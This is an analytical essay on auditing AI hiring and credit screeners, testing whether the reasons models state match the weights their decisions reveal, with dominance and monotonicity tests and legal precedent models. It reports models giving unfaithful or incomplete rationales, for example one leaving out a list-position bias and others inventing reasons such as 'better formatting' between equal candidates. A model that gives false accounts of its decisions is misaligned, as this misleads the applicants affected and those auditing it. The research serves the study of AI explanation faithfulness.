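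The same goes for any criterion the auditor leaves out. All of Chupilkin's job applicants had eight years of relevant experience, which is sensible in a study of demographic bias but means that the regression can't estimate a weight for experience. In a factorial design, an omitted criterion that never varies just goes unmeasured, but in a real pool, where it may vary, omitting it can distort the other weights. If employer prestige improves an applicant's chances and experienced applicants tend to come from famous firms, a regression without prestige will attribute some of its effect to experience, and Ana's rationale will look better supported than it is.

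## Do the reasons models give match the weights their decisions reveal?

The weights an auditor estimates describe a model's decisions on average, but each rationale is about one applicant. So if experience has a small weight yet often appears in the rationales, that alone doesn't show that the rationales are false.

### A light criterion can decide a close case

The effect of a criterion in a single case depends on its weight and on how far the applicant differs from some point of comparison. For criterion $j$, its contribution is

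$$c_j = w_j\,(x_j - r_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight, $x_j$ the applicant's value and $r_j$ the value it is compared with. The contributions add up to the gap between the two overall scores. Suppose the comparison is again with someone who just passes, with 7 for skill, 5 for experience and 5 for writing.

Another applicant, Eve, has 7 for skill, 6 for experience and 3 for writing. Her contributions are 0, +0.3 and −0.4, so she scores 5.9 and the model rejects her. "Weak writing" is the right reason to give her, even though writing has the smallest weight in the formula, 0.2. An auditor who called that reason unfaithful because of the small weight would repeat the mistake about Ben, treating a reason about one applicant as a claim about the whole pool.

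Counting reasons across the pool doesn't fix this. Suppose the model accepts the top half of each of two applicant pools and truthfully tells each rejected applicant which criterion lowered their score most compared with their pool's average. The three criteria are independent and follow bell curves. In the first pool, they all vary equally. In the second, everyone has already passed a skills test, so skill varies only a quarter as much as the other two.

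| Criterion | Weight | Share of rationales, first pool | Share of rationales, second pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.5 | 58% | 14% |
| Experience | 0.3 | 28% | 55% |
| Writing | 0.2 | 14% | 31% |

Every rationale in both pools is faithful, and the model uses the same weights in both, but in the second pool it cites the criterion it weights most heavily least often. An auditor who compared citation rates with weights would judge the model's reasons faithful in the first pool and made up in the second.

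If a criterion has no effect on any applicant, citing it as a reason is always wrong, however large the difference in that criterion is. When a criterion's weight is exactly zero, the auditor only has to check that the zero isn't an average of opposite effects on different applicants.

### The attribute a model calls most important

Freedman and Toni checked whether the attribute a model named as most important in each choice was the one that contributed most, according to an equation they had fitted to that model's earlier choices. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each with four attributes that were low, medium or high. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The models had to give their choice and the single most important attribute, for example "A. Safety". The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B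 and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and less reasoning.

The equation predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute it weighted most matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano with less reasoning, choosing between software products, to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning, choosing between policies.

The overall figure makes the match look worse than it was. The researchers took the top attribute from the side that the equation predicted, so when the equation got the choice wrong, the model's reason almost always counted as a mismatch too. Among the choices the equation got right, the match rate must have been about 76% (61.0 divided by 80.4). A reason also counts as a mismatch if it names an attribute that came a close second. In the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest together, the stated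 reason differed from the top attribute 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Ana lost 2.1 points on experience and 2.0 on skill compared with full marks, so if a model told her "limited skill", this test would count that as a mismatch because of a 0.1-point difference.

On the other hand, the test is fairly easy. A model would naturally name an attribute on which its chosen option was better, and there are often only one or two. If the levels were drawn evenly, each option was better on exactly one attribute in 24% of the pairs. By a rough calculation, a model that named one of its choice's advantages at random would match about two-thirds of the time when the equation predicted the choice correctly. The actual rate of 76% is only a little higher.

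Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without choosing an option. The highest-scoring attribute matched the equation 61.3% of the time. The reason a model gave with its choice was therefore no better a guide to that choice than an estimate it made without choosing. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label border, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases. But a model could avoid such absurd reasons through common sense, without any access to how it had decided.

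The equation has been the standard so far, but it could be wrong. The researchers checked it by changing one attribute at a time in 314 cases where it disagreed with the stated reason, drawn from three of their settings.

| Change to the attribute | Choice changed, equation's top attribute | Choice changed, stated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from both options | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

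When the two disagreed, the attribute identified by the equation usually mattered more than the one the model stated. Still, removing the stated attribute changed the choice more than a third of the time, so many of these reasons may have named a contributing factor but not the principal one. Some of those changes must be noise, because two answers from the same model to reordered or repeated versions of the same problem agreed on the choice only 73% of the time. That figure covers all the models and includes the effect of reordering, so it probably overstates the noise in the table, but the stated attributes still had less effect than the raw percentages suggest.

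### Whether models can report their weights

A model might name the wrong attribute because it doesn't know its own weights, or because it knows them but applies them badly to the case. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested the first possibility by giving models weights that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights from −100 to +100 on five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices, without showing them the weights.

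After training, the weights estimated from the models' new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models, without access to those choices, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which hadn't been trained on these characters, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports can't have come from common sense about what people like.

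A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers estimated each character's five weights from only 50 choices, and errors in those estimates lower the correlation. After the researchers trained the models further on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved reports about decisions where the models used the weights they already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

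A model's report may be accurate without coming from its decision process. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes, training a model to choose like Macbeth could also teach it that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, a fact it could then recite. A rationale based on that fact would be faithful as long as the fact stayed true. But if the employer changed the prompt and the weights in the model's decisions shifted, the model might keep giving the old description.

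In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models. Early in training, the largest model's choices already matched the intended weights well, at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only about 0.25. After three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained it to report anything. The smaller models eventually chose about as well as the largest one but did not learn to report accurately, and two of them gave reports that correlated negatively with their weights. A screening model trained on an employer's past decisions could likewise decide much as the employer would but give inaccurate reasons.

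The researchers also looked inside the models for signs that reports and decisions had a common cause. They compared which of the trained components mattered for choosing with which mattered for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. The groups overlapped, so the measure can't show whether an individual model's reports are grounded in its decisions. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor seldom has.

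Without special training, models may do worse. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout decide whether to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. They also asked the models how bad a missed case and a deferral would be compared with a false alarm. These stated weights, combined with the probabilities the models gave, reproduced between 24% and 58% of the models' decisions, while weights estimated from the decisions reproduced between 61% and 82%. The estimated weights had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions, but this probably explains little of the gap, since there were only a few numbers to fit. Asking about a particular patient improved the match for two of the models but made it clearly worse for DeepSeek-R1.

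### Counting how often a reason appears

An easier method is to collect many rationales and count how often each factor appears. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels and give a reason in a sentence or two. They randomised the order of the list and seven hotel attributes, including price, guest rating and whether the hotel belonged to a chain. For each model, they ranked the attributes by their effect on recommendations and by how often they appeared in the reasons. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.59 and 0.85, depending on the model.

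Comparing citation rates with average effects has the problem that the two pools above illustrate. But the hotels' attributes varied independently and by fixed amounts, so no attribute was cited less just because the hotels hardly differed on it. The ranking is therefore some evidence that the reasons broadly followed the decisions, though it can't show whether a given recommendation came with the right reason.

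The clearest gap was list position, which accounted for 4.1% of the total measured effect but appeared in no more than 0.7% of the reasons. Even completely honest reasons might rarely include it, because across all the models the first hotel had an advantage of only 2 to 4 percentage points over each of the others. Position may therefore have changed as few as two or three recommendations in every hundred. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the advantage was about 26 points, which implies that it recommended the first hotel roughly 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a model that ignored position. Position must have decided around a fifth of its recommendations but hardly ever appeared in its reasons, so those reasons were incomplete.

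Chain membership was the reverse case. One model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons, although on average it lowered a hotel's chances by only 1.8 points. Some of those mentions may have been right, because larger effects in opposite directions can average out to a small one. The effect did vary by traveller, but chains were roughly neutral for business travellers and a disadvantage for the other two groups, so many strong effects in their favour seem unlikely.

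Weller and Barkett found a similar mismatch in their credit test, on an attribute that matters more. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled an applicant's status as a foreign worker as highly important in 56.8% of cases. The attribute's share of the weight in the model's decisions was 15% before the researchers described the bank's policy to it, slightly more than the bank's own 13%, and only 3% afterwards. The researchers do not say which set of decisions the labels belong to. If they belong to the later set, the model's labels appear to overstate its reliance on a protected attribute that it largely ignored, which is the opposite of the usual worry about concealed bias. The mismatch is much weaker if they belong to the earlier set.

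Even the 3% isn't conclusive about single applicants, because the researchers scaled each attribute by how much it varied. An attribute that is the same for nearly everyone gets a small weight, even if it strongly affects the decisions about the few applicants who differ.

### How much a mismatch proves

Every comparison in this section uses a fitted equation to stand in for the model's real decision process. Hoffmann and colleagues call their weighted sum a summary of average effects and do not assume that Gemini computes a sum. Freedman and Toni also tried two equations that were more flexible than their first, and any two of the three agreed on the top attribute in about 93% to 96% of cases. The form of the equation therefore explains few of the mismatches they found. But all three equations used the same four attributes and the same choices, so they could share an error.

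An auditor also has to allow for uncertainty in the weights. Suppose the estimates for Ana's model are 0.5 for skill, 0.3 for experience and 0.2 for writing, each with a standard error of 0.03. Ana was 7 points short of full marks on experience, which lowered her score by 2.1 ± 0.21, and 4 points short on skill, which lowered it by 2.0 ± 0.12. If the errors are independent, the difference is 0.1 ± 0.24, so the auditor can't tell which lowered her score more and can't fault the model for naming either one. But writing lowered her score by only 0.4, so if the model had named it as the main reason, the weights would be good evidence against that explanation.

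A mismatch can also arise because the auditor and the model mean different things by the same word. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found this problem in a study of 1,396 people who said what they valued in answers from AI models and then rated about 29,000 such answers. People who valued a quality highly didn't favour answers that scored higher on the researchers' text-based measure of it, but they did prefer answers from models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. With the text measures alone, the participants' stated values would have seemed not to match their ratings. Similarly, "limited experience" in a model's rationale might refer to how relevant Ana's previous jobs seemed. If the auditor's regression counts only years, it may give experience a low weight and make an accurate rationale look false.

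A single mismatch between a stated reason and the estimated weights usually calls for further testing, most directly by editing the application and running it again. A pattern of mismatches is stronger evidence, especially when the stated factor contributes almost nothing under any reasonable estimate, or when a factor like list position decides many cases but never appears in the reasons.

The partial match justifies a little trust in the rationales. They name a sensible and often important factor, so they are useful for deciding what to test first, but they are less suitable where the exact ranking matters. If a lender used a model like those in Freedman and Toni's experiments to write its credit notices, and the 76% carried over, about one notice in four would name the wrong factor as the most important. Many of those errors would involve near-ties, so listing the top two or three factors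 would probably work better.

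## Which pairs of decisions can no weighing of the stated criteria explain?

An acceptance that is surprising under the estimated weights may be likely under others. The fitted equation gave Cal, who has a skill of 7, only a 4% chance of acceptance, but a model that used only skill, with a cutoff of 7, would always accept Cal and reject Ana. To rule out every possible weighing, an auditor needs a different kind of pair.

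Suppose that Cal's scores are 6, 3 and 7 instead.

| Applicant | Skill | Experience | Writing | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 8 | 3.0 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 5.5 | Reject |
| Cal | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3.0 + 0.9 + 1.4 = 5.3 | Accept |

Ana and Cal have equal skill and experience, and Ana writes better. If the model accepts Cal and rejects Ana for limited experience, no weighting of these criteria can explain both decisions, because Cal is not ahead on any of them.

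### Dominance and monotonicity

The vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ lists an applicant's scores on the $m$ criteria, with higher scores being better. Applicant $x$ *dominates* applicant $y$ if $x_i \ge y_i$ on every criterion and $x_j > y_j$ on at least one. If $x$ dominates $y$ but the model rejects $x$ and accepts $y$, the pair is a *dominance violation*. A decision rule is *monotone* if raising an applicant's score on one criterion, with the others unchanged, never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

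No monotone rule can produce a dominance violation. Suppose the rule accepts $y$. We can turn $y$ into $x$ in $m$ steps by raising the first criterion from $y_1$ to $x_1$, then the second from $y_2$ to $x_2$, and so on. No step can turn the acceptance into a rejection, so the rule accepts $x$ too.

The proof covers any policy that never penalises an improvement. This includes floors, checklists, the policy that ignores experience once skill reaches 8, and any weighted sum without negative weights.

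Conversely, if a file of decisions contains no dominance violation and no two identical applicants with different results, at least one monotone rule fits the whole file, namely "accept anyone who is at least as good on every criterion as somebody the model accepted". That rule may be a poor way to hire people, but because it fits, an auditor who finds neither kind of pair can't rule out overall judgment from the decisions alone.

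Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) call this property *weak* monotonicity in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*. Their *strong* version requires that a higher value on one feature never lead to a worse outcome, however much the other features differ. Ana and Ben have the same experience, so a model strongly monotone in experience would have to treat them alike. The auditor who objected to Ben's acceptance was in effect demanding strong monotonicity, which only a model that decides on experience alone can satisfy.

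### The same test in the law of precedent

Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument, meaning that if the weaker claim succeeded, the stronger one must succeed too. The philosopher John Horty used it as the basis for the *result model*, a formal account of precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) illustrates the model with trade secret disputes. Each case is a set of *factors*, which are facts that favour one side. It helps the plaintiff if they took security measures or the defendant deceived them, and it helps the defendant if anyone could reverse-engineer the product or the plaintiff had disclosed the secret.

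| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security measures | Reverse-engineerable, disclosed | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Security measures, deception | Reverse-engineerable | Defendant |

The second plaintiff had every favorable factor the first had, plus the deception, and one fewer unfavorable factor. If the first plaintiff won, the second should have won too. Cal is like the first plaintiff and Ana is like the second.

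The result model gives a precise version of Schauer's point that a stated reason shifts the burden of argument. Any factor on the other side is enough to escape a precedent, however minor it is. Ben's 9 for skill therefore frees the model from having to treat Ana as it treated him, but nothing in Cal's file does the same. (*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of Horty's *reason model*, which also records which factors the judge relied on.)

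Once a file contains a violation, its decisions require contradictory outcomes in later cases. Di Florio and colleagues add a third case with all four factors, where the first case requires a win for the plaintiff and the second a win for the defendant. Horty avoids this problem in his models by assuming that past decisions are consistent, but real courts contradict each other, and lawyers usually resolve the conflict by following the more recent decision of the higher court. An employer might similarly say that it changed its screening policy after accepting Cal, which would be a good answer if true.

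### What the auditor has to know about the two files

The proof depends on complete and accurate scores. If the job needs German and Cal speaks it but Ana doesn't, an auditor whose list of criteria leaves out languages could wrongly conclude that Ana dominates Cal. An employer could exploit this by looking for some advantage of Cal's afterwards, which was Costa's worry about prosecutors. The employer should therefore name its criteria before the auditor starts looking for pairs.

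Rounding can also create a false violation. If Ana's experience is 2.6 and Cal's is 3.4, both become 3 in the auditor's table. On the unrounded figures, Ana scores 5.38 and Cal 5.42, so Cal is ahead.

Each criterion also needs an agreed direction, such as more experience being better, and overqualification is the usual exception. An employer may turn down someone with twenty years of experience because it expects them to leave soon or ask for more money. Hoffmann and colleagues found no such penalty in Gemini's ratings, but another model or prompt might produce one. The auditor can score closeness to the required level instead, or leave out pairs in which the stronger applicant exceeds it.

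It is clearer in credit than in hiring which direction a factor should count. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give the example that more overdue payments should never lower a borrower's estimated chance of default. In hiring, Roy and colleagues showed specialists pairs of CVs that differed by one qualification, with the edit highlighted. The specialists preferred the CV that was supposed to be stronger in only 79.6% of 186 judgments, and in the rest they saw no difference or preferred the other one. Some of those answers may have been careless, but an auditor should probably still check that the employer regards the difference as an improvement.

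Finally, Ana and Cal must have faced the same cutoff, so if the employer is filling a fixed number of places, both must come from the same batch. Changing the employer's description can also matter. In *Signal or Noise?*, Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) had three models score CVs for a multinational, for a startup and for no named company. GPT's scores shifted strongly with the company, Gemini's shifted somewhat and Claude's hardly at all.

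### When chance reverses the order

Suppose the model is partly random, and accepts Ana with probability 0.6 and Cal with probability 0.5. Ana's better writing helps her, as it should. But if the employer runs the model once on each application, the chance that it rejects Ana and accepts Cal is

$$(1 - 0.6) \times 0.5 = 0.20.$$

Suppose a model's decisions are partly random. Given two applicants, one stronger on the stated criteria, it favors the stronger 30% of the time, favors the weaker 20% of the time, and treats them alike the other 50%. One reversal is therefore weak evidence against the model. For a random model, monotonicity should mean that an improvement never lowers the *probability* of acceptance, and this model meets that definition.

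The auditor can run each application many times and compare the acceptance rates, but this takes more runs than one might expect. With 20 runs each, Cal still gets more acceptances than Ana about 21% of the time, because ties become less common as the number of runs grows. This falls to about 7% with 100 runs each and 0.2% with 400. The auditor should therefore check whether Cal's lead is too large to be noise. If the model accepted Cal in 70 runs out of 100 and Ana in 50, the gap would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to arise by chance.

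An auditor who has only old records can't rerun anything, but can still use a large file. If $p_x$ and $p_y$ are the acceptance probabilities of the stronger and weaker applicants, and the runs are independent, then $p_x \ge p_y$ implies

$$p_y(1 - p_x) \le p_x(1 - p_y).$$

The left side is the chance of a reversal and the right side is the chance of the correct order. So among dominated pairs that received different decisions, we should expect no more than half to be reversed. In the Ana and Cal example, the figure is 40%. If 70% of many such pairs are reversed, then chance alone is a poor explanation. (Pairs that share an applicant aren't independent, so the auditor needs more of them than a simple count suggests.)

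A model can give different answers to the same input even when its *temperature*, the control for randomness in its output, is set to zero, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. Roy and colleagues used that setting and still ran every CV 20 times.

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, measured how repeatable the scores are. He submitted the same CVs three times to 13 chatbot versions from eight companies, then calculated the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between CVs rather than differences between runs. It was at least 0.90 for three versions, between 0.75 and 0.90 for most of the others, and below 0.50 for two.

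Even a good correlation leaves room for reversals. If a model's scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 10 and an intraclass correlation of 0.80, the typical error in one score is

$$10 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.80} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}.$$

On that scale, Ana and Cal would score 55 and 53. If the errors are normally distributed, Cal would outscore Ana in about 38% of runs.

The slower version of Gemini had one of the highest correlations in Webster's study, yet its scores for the weakest CV had a standard deviation of nearly 30% of their mean. The correlation could still be high because it depends on how large the noise is relative to the gaps between CVs, and those gaps were large. Webster also found significant drift from one run to the next in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, when about two would be expected by chance. The models are from mid-2025, and newer ones may score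 more consistently.

If the employer ran the model only once, the decision about Ana depended partly on chance. The model's rationale for that decision omits this, so even an honest rationale from a noisy model is slightly incomplete.

### Order and wording

Repeated runs don't remove an error that is the same every time. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to pick the stronger of two CVs, all four picked it more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor who always listed Ana before Cal would find a "violation" in every batch. When Vohra and Ravikiran had five other recent models rank four candidates, the bias was much smaller and favored the candidate listed first, who gained about a tenth of a place.

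The simplest control is to show each pair in both orders and count only the reversals that appear in both. With four applicants there are 24 orders, and Roy and colleagues used all of them. The auditor can also have the model score each applicant separately, as Chen and Xiao did. This removes the effect of order but not the effect of presentation, which changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of the pairwise results from their small open models. One comparison in five was between equally qualified candidates, where a change matters less, but that still leaves a lot of instability. The auditor therefore needs several versions of Ana's and Cal's CVs, with the same facts in different words.

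The instructions to the model need rewording too. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased theirs by hand, Gemma 3 12B chose the better-qualified candidate 69% of the time, down from 96%. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell only from 97% to 95%.

### How often models choose the weaker applicant

Castleman and colleagues ran the largest of these dominance tests. They extracted the required and preferred qualifications from 186 real job advertisements and generated CVs that met exactly the required ones. They made stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing one, two or three required ones. In each pair, the better candidate is known because they have all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. The model could pick either candidate or abstain.

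A model's validity score is the share of pairs in which it picked the stronger candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 0.96, and the other eight models all scored below 0.95. But the failures include abstentions, and declining to choose between Ana and Cal isn't the same as choosing Cal. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often each model picked the weaker candidate, calculated by multiplying its error rate by the share of its errors that were wrong picks.

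| Model | Stronger chosen, one qualification apart | Stronger chosen, three apart | Stronger chosen, average | Weaker chosen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 94% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 93% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 98% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 97% | 90% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% | 84% | 1.0% |
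| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 76% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 73% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 67% | 2.0% |

So all of these models except Llama 3.1 8B seldom chose the weaker candidate. They chose the stronger one less often when the CVs were ones that Castleman and colleagues had adapted from real CVs on Reddit, mainly because they abstained more. For software engineering jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 92% of those pairs and abstained in the other 8%. GPT-5 did so in 87% and abstained in 13%.

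If genuine reversals are this rare, finding one is informative, provided that the auditor has accounted for order effects and noise. But many employers don't let the model abstain. A model that can't tell two applicants apart but has to choose may do little better than guess, and some of these abstentions would then become violations.

The study also found that when two candidates had identical relevant qualifications, some models acknowledged this and then chose one anyway, giving a false reason such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Readers could tell that the reason was false by comparing the two CVs, without estimating any weights.

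Roy and colleagues ran a similar test on four newer open-weight models, but had them score each CV on its own. Removing one required qualification lowered the average score in 79% to 100% of the 14 jobs, depending on the model, and removing three lowered it in 93% to 100%. The remaining jobs include those where the score didn't change, so after three removals each model's average score rose in at most one job. The yes-or-no decisions again revealed less. Removing one or two required qualifications didn't reduce Nemotron's shortlisting rate for any job. Accepting both versions of a CV isn't a dominance violation, but a test based only on decisions will find few violations if the model accepts nearly everyone.

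An earlier experiment used criminal records instead of CVs. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects from a real dataset. They made ten altered copies of each record, some better and some worse, by changing the number of past crimes or switching the charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Some of the 78 may have been noise, because each suspect's altered records gave several chances for a reversal. GPT-3.5-turbo is now long out of date, but the method still works for any screener an auditor can rerun.

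### Few pairs to test

An auditor who can't create applicants has to find dominated pairs in the pool, and they become scarce as the criteria multiply. If $m$ criteria are independent and ties are negligible, the chance that one of two random applicants dominates the other is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m.$$

With three criteria, one applicant is better than the other on every criterion in a quarter of all pairs. With ten, this is true of about one pair in 500, and the model may have made the same decision for both applicants in most of those pairs.

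Pairs in which one applicant beats the other on every criterion are usually more common in real pools than if the criteria were unrelated, because applicants who are strong on one criterion tend to be strong on others. If scores follow bell curves and every two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one of two random applicants beats the other on all $m$ criteria is $2/(m+1)$, which is still 18% with ten criteria.

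The auditor can also ask the employer which criteria matter more. Chen and Ye define *pairwise monotonicity* for cases where one feature should always outweigh another. For example, an additional felony should raise a predicted risk of reoffending at least as much as an additional misdemeanour. Suppose the employer agrees that a point of skill is worth at least as much as a point of writing. Then Ana, with scores of 6, 3 and 8, should do at least as well as someone with 5, 3 and 9, although neither dominates the other. If the employer ranks all the criteria this way, on a common scale, a much larger share of pairs can be compared.

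| Criteria | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent, with an agreed order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 35% |

The last column assumes that all the criteria vary in the same way. The gain is large for one extra question to the employer, but the test then depends on the employer's answer. A violation would show only that the model departs from the employer's order of importance, which is a weaker charge than that it rejected someone at least as good on every criterion as someone it accepted.

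### What a violation proves

If the auditor has checked the files and ruled out chance, the model's treatment of Ana and Cal shows that it can't have based its decisions only on the stated criteria, each counted in its agreed direction. Ben's acceptance couldn't show this. But the model's rationale for Ana's decision could still be true.

Fluri and colleagues note that an inconsistency shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Under the original formula, the mistake was accepting Cal. Perhaps the model misread Cal's CV and gave 8 for skill instead of 6, which would raise Cal's score to 6.3. Ana's 5.5 would still be correct, and two more points of experience would still have got her the job, so the model's rationale for rejecting her would be faithful despite the error in Cal's score.

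Misreadings like this are common enough to matter. Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for three required qualifications, then asked models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. MiniMax-M3 detected 26% of the removals and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%. The model could also have misread Ana's file. If it overlooked one of her jobs, "limited experience" might be the real reason it rejected her, even though it was wrong about her experience.

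A model can also violate dominance without misreading anything or using hidden information. Sharma and Wehrheim describe a small decision tree for loans, trained on five examples in which people with longer employment contracts never got worse results. The tree classifies all five correctly, but it offers a high loan to someone with an income of 30,000 and a contract of length 9, and only a medium loan to the same person with a contract of length 10. This happened because the learning algorithm generalized badly to cases missing from its training data.

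The remaining possible cause, and the one that worries people most, is a factor the rationale never mentions, such as Ana's sex or address. The auditor can't distinguish this from the other causes using one violation, but might be able to with several if the rejected applicants shared a feature that the accepted ones lacked. Changing that feature directly would be a better test. To check whether the model misread a CV, the auditor can ask it to extract each applicant's qualifications, then compare its answers with the CVs.

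Finding no violations doesn't show that the stated reasons are true, either. The model that decides on skill alone and writes "limited experience" regardless would reject both Ana and Cal. Its decisions are monotone, since more skill never hurts an applicant and nothing else matters, so it would pass a dominance test on any number of applicants while giving some of them a false reason.

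## Can stated reasons contradict each other when neither applicant is better on everything?

A dominance test uses only the model's decisions. If the model explains its acceptances as well as its rejections, an auditor can also check whether its reasons for accepting some applicants contradict its reasons for rejecting others.

| Applicant | Strengths | Weakness | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
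| Fay | Strong skills | Short experience | Reject | Short experience |
| Gus | Strong skills, good references | Short experience | Accept | Strong skills |

The decisions are easy to reconcile, because Gus's references may have made the difference, but the stated reasons are harder to reconcile. If short experience was enough to reject Fay despite her strong skills, then strong skills should not have been enough to accept Gus, who also had short experience. The rationale for accepting him left out whatever set him apart from Fay.

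If Gus also wrote badly and Fay didn't, neither applicant would be better on everything, but the two stated reasons would still rank skills and experience in opposite orders.

### Horty's reason model

The philosopher John Horty worked out the logic of such clashes for courts. His *reason model* of precedent builds on a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. In this model, a past decision ranks the reasons in the case, and later courts must not contradict that ranking.

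*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines a *reason* as a set of factors that all favour the same side. It represents a decided case as a triple $(s, X, x)$, where $s$ is the set of factors present, $x$ is the outcome, and $X$ is the reason given for it. The decision ranks $X$, and any larger reason that contains $X$, above every set of opposing factors in $s$. The rankings from all the decisions make up the *priority order*. The decisions are inconsistent if they rank some reason $Y$ above $Y'$ and also $Y'$ above $Y$.

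For Fay and Gus, the rankings are:

- Fay: {short experience} above {strong skills}
- Gus, as explained: {strong skills} above {short experience}
- Gus, if the model also cites his references: {strong skills, good references} above {short experience}

Citing the references removes the conflict between the last ranking and Fay's, because skills and references together can outweigh something that skills alone can't.

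Under these definitions, an acceptance and a rejection conflict exactly when the accepted applicant has every weakness cited against the rejected one and the rejected applicant has every strength cited for the accepted one. The auditor who compared Ana with Ben checked only the first condition, by noticing that Ben shared Ana's limited experience. If the model accepted Ben for "strong skills" and Ana's 6 doesn't count as strong, there is no conflict. Strong skills outweighed short experience in Ben's case, and short experience outweighed strong writing in Ana's, which matches the order of the weights in the formula (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2).

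Di Florio and colleagues also mention a *strict model*, in which a precedent applies to every case where its reason holds. The auditor assumed something like this in the original argument.

### Exceptions that would have covered Fay

Lawyers often describe precedent as rules that later courts narrow. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on A. W. B. Simpson, held that a later court may only add restrictions to the earlier rule, and that the narrower rule must still support the results of the earlier cases that relied on it. Horty showed that this account is equivalent to the reason model.

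Suppose the employer rejected Fay under the rule "reject applicants with short experience" and needs an exception to accept Gus. The exception "unless they have good references" works because Fay had none. "Unless they have strong skills" doesn't work because Fay had strong skills, so the employer should have accepted Fay too.

This partly answers Judge Costa's worry about differences found afterwards. Pointing out that Gus speaks German may explain the decisions, but it can't reconcile the reasons, because the model's stated reason was his skills. To rely on his German, the employer would have to admit that the stated reason was incomplete.

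### Honest reasons can conflict

A theorem by Liu and colleagues shows how much the reason model assumes. Suppose we delete every uncited strength from the accepted applicants' files and every uncited weakness from the rejected applicants' files. The original decisions and reasons are consistent if and only if some monotone rule gives the same decisions on the trimmed files. Deleting Gus's references makes his file identical to Fay's, so no rule can accept him and reject her.

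Under the reason model, a cited reason therefore counts as enough by itself to outweigh everything on the other side, though a short rationale may not imply this. Suppose a model awards 5 points for strong skills, 4 for good references and 3 for strong writing, deducts 6 for short experience, and accepts anyone whose total is zero or more. Eight applicants all have short experience, and each has a different combination of the three strengths, from none to all three. The model accepts the four with at least two strengths and rejects the others. Its stated reason is the strength worth the most points for each accepted applicant, and "short experience" for each rejected one.

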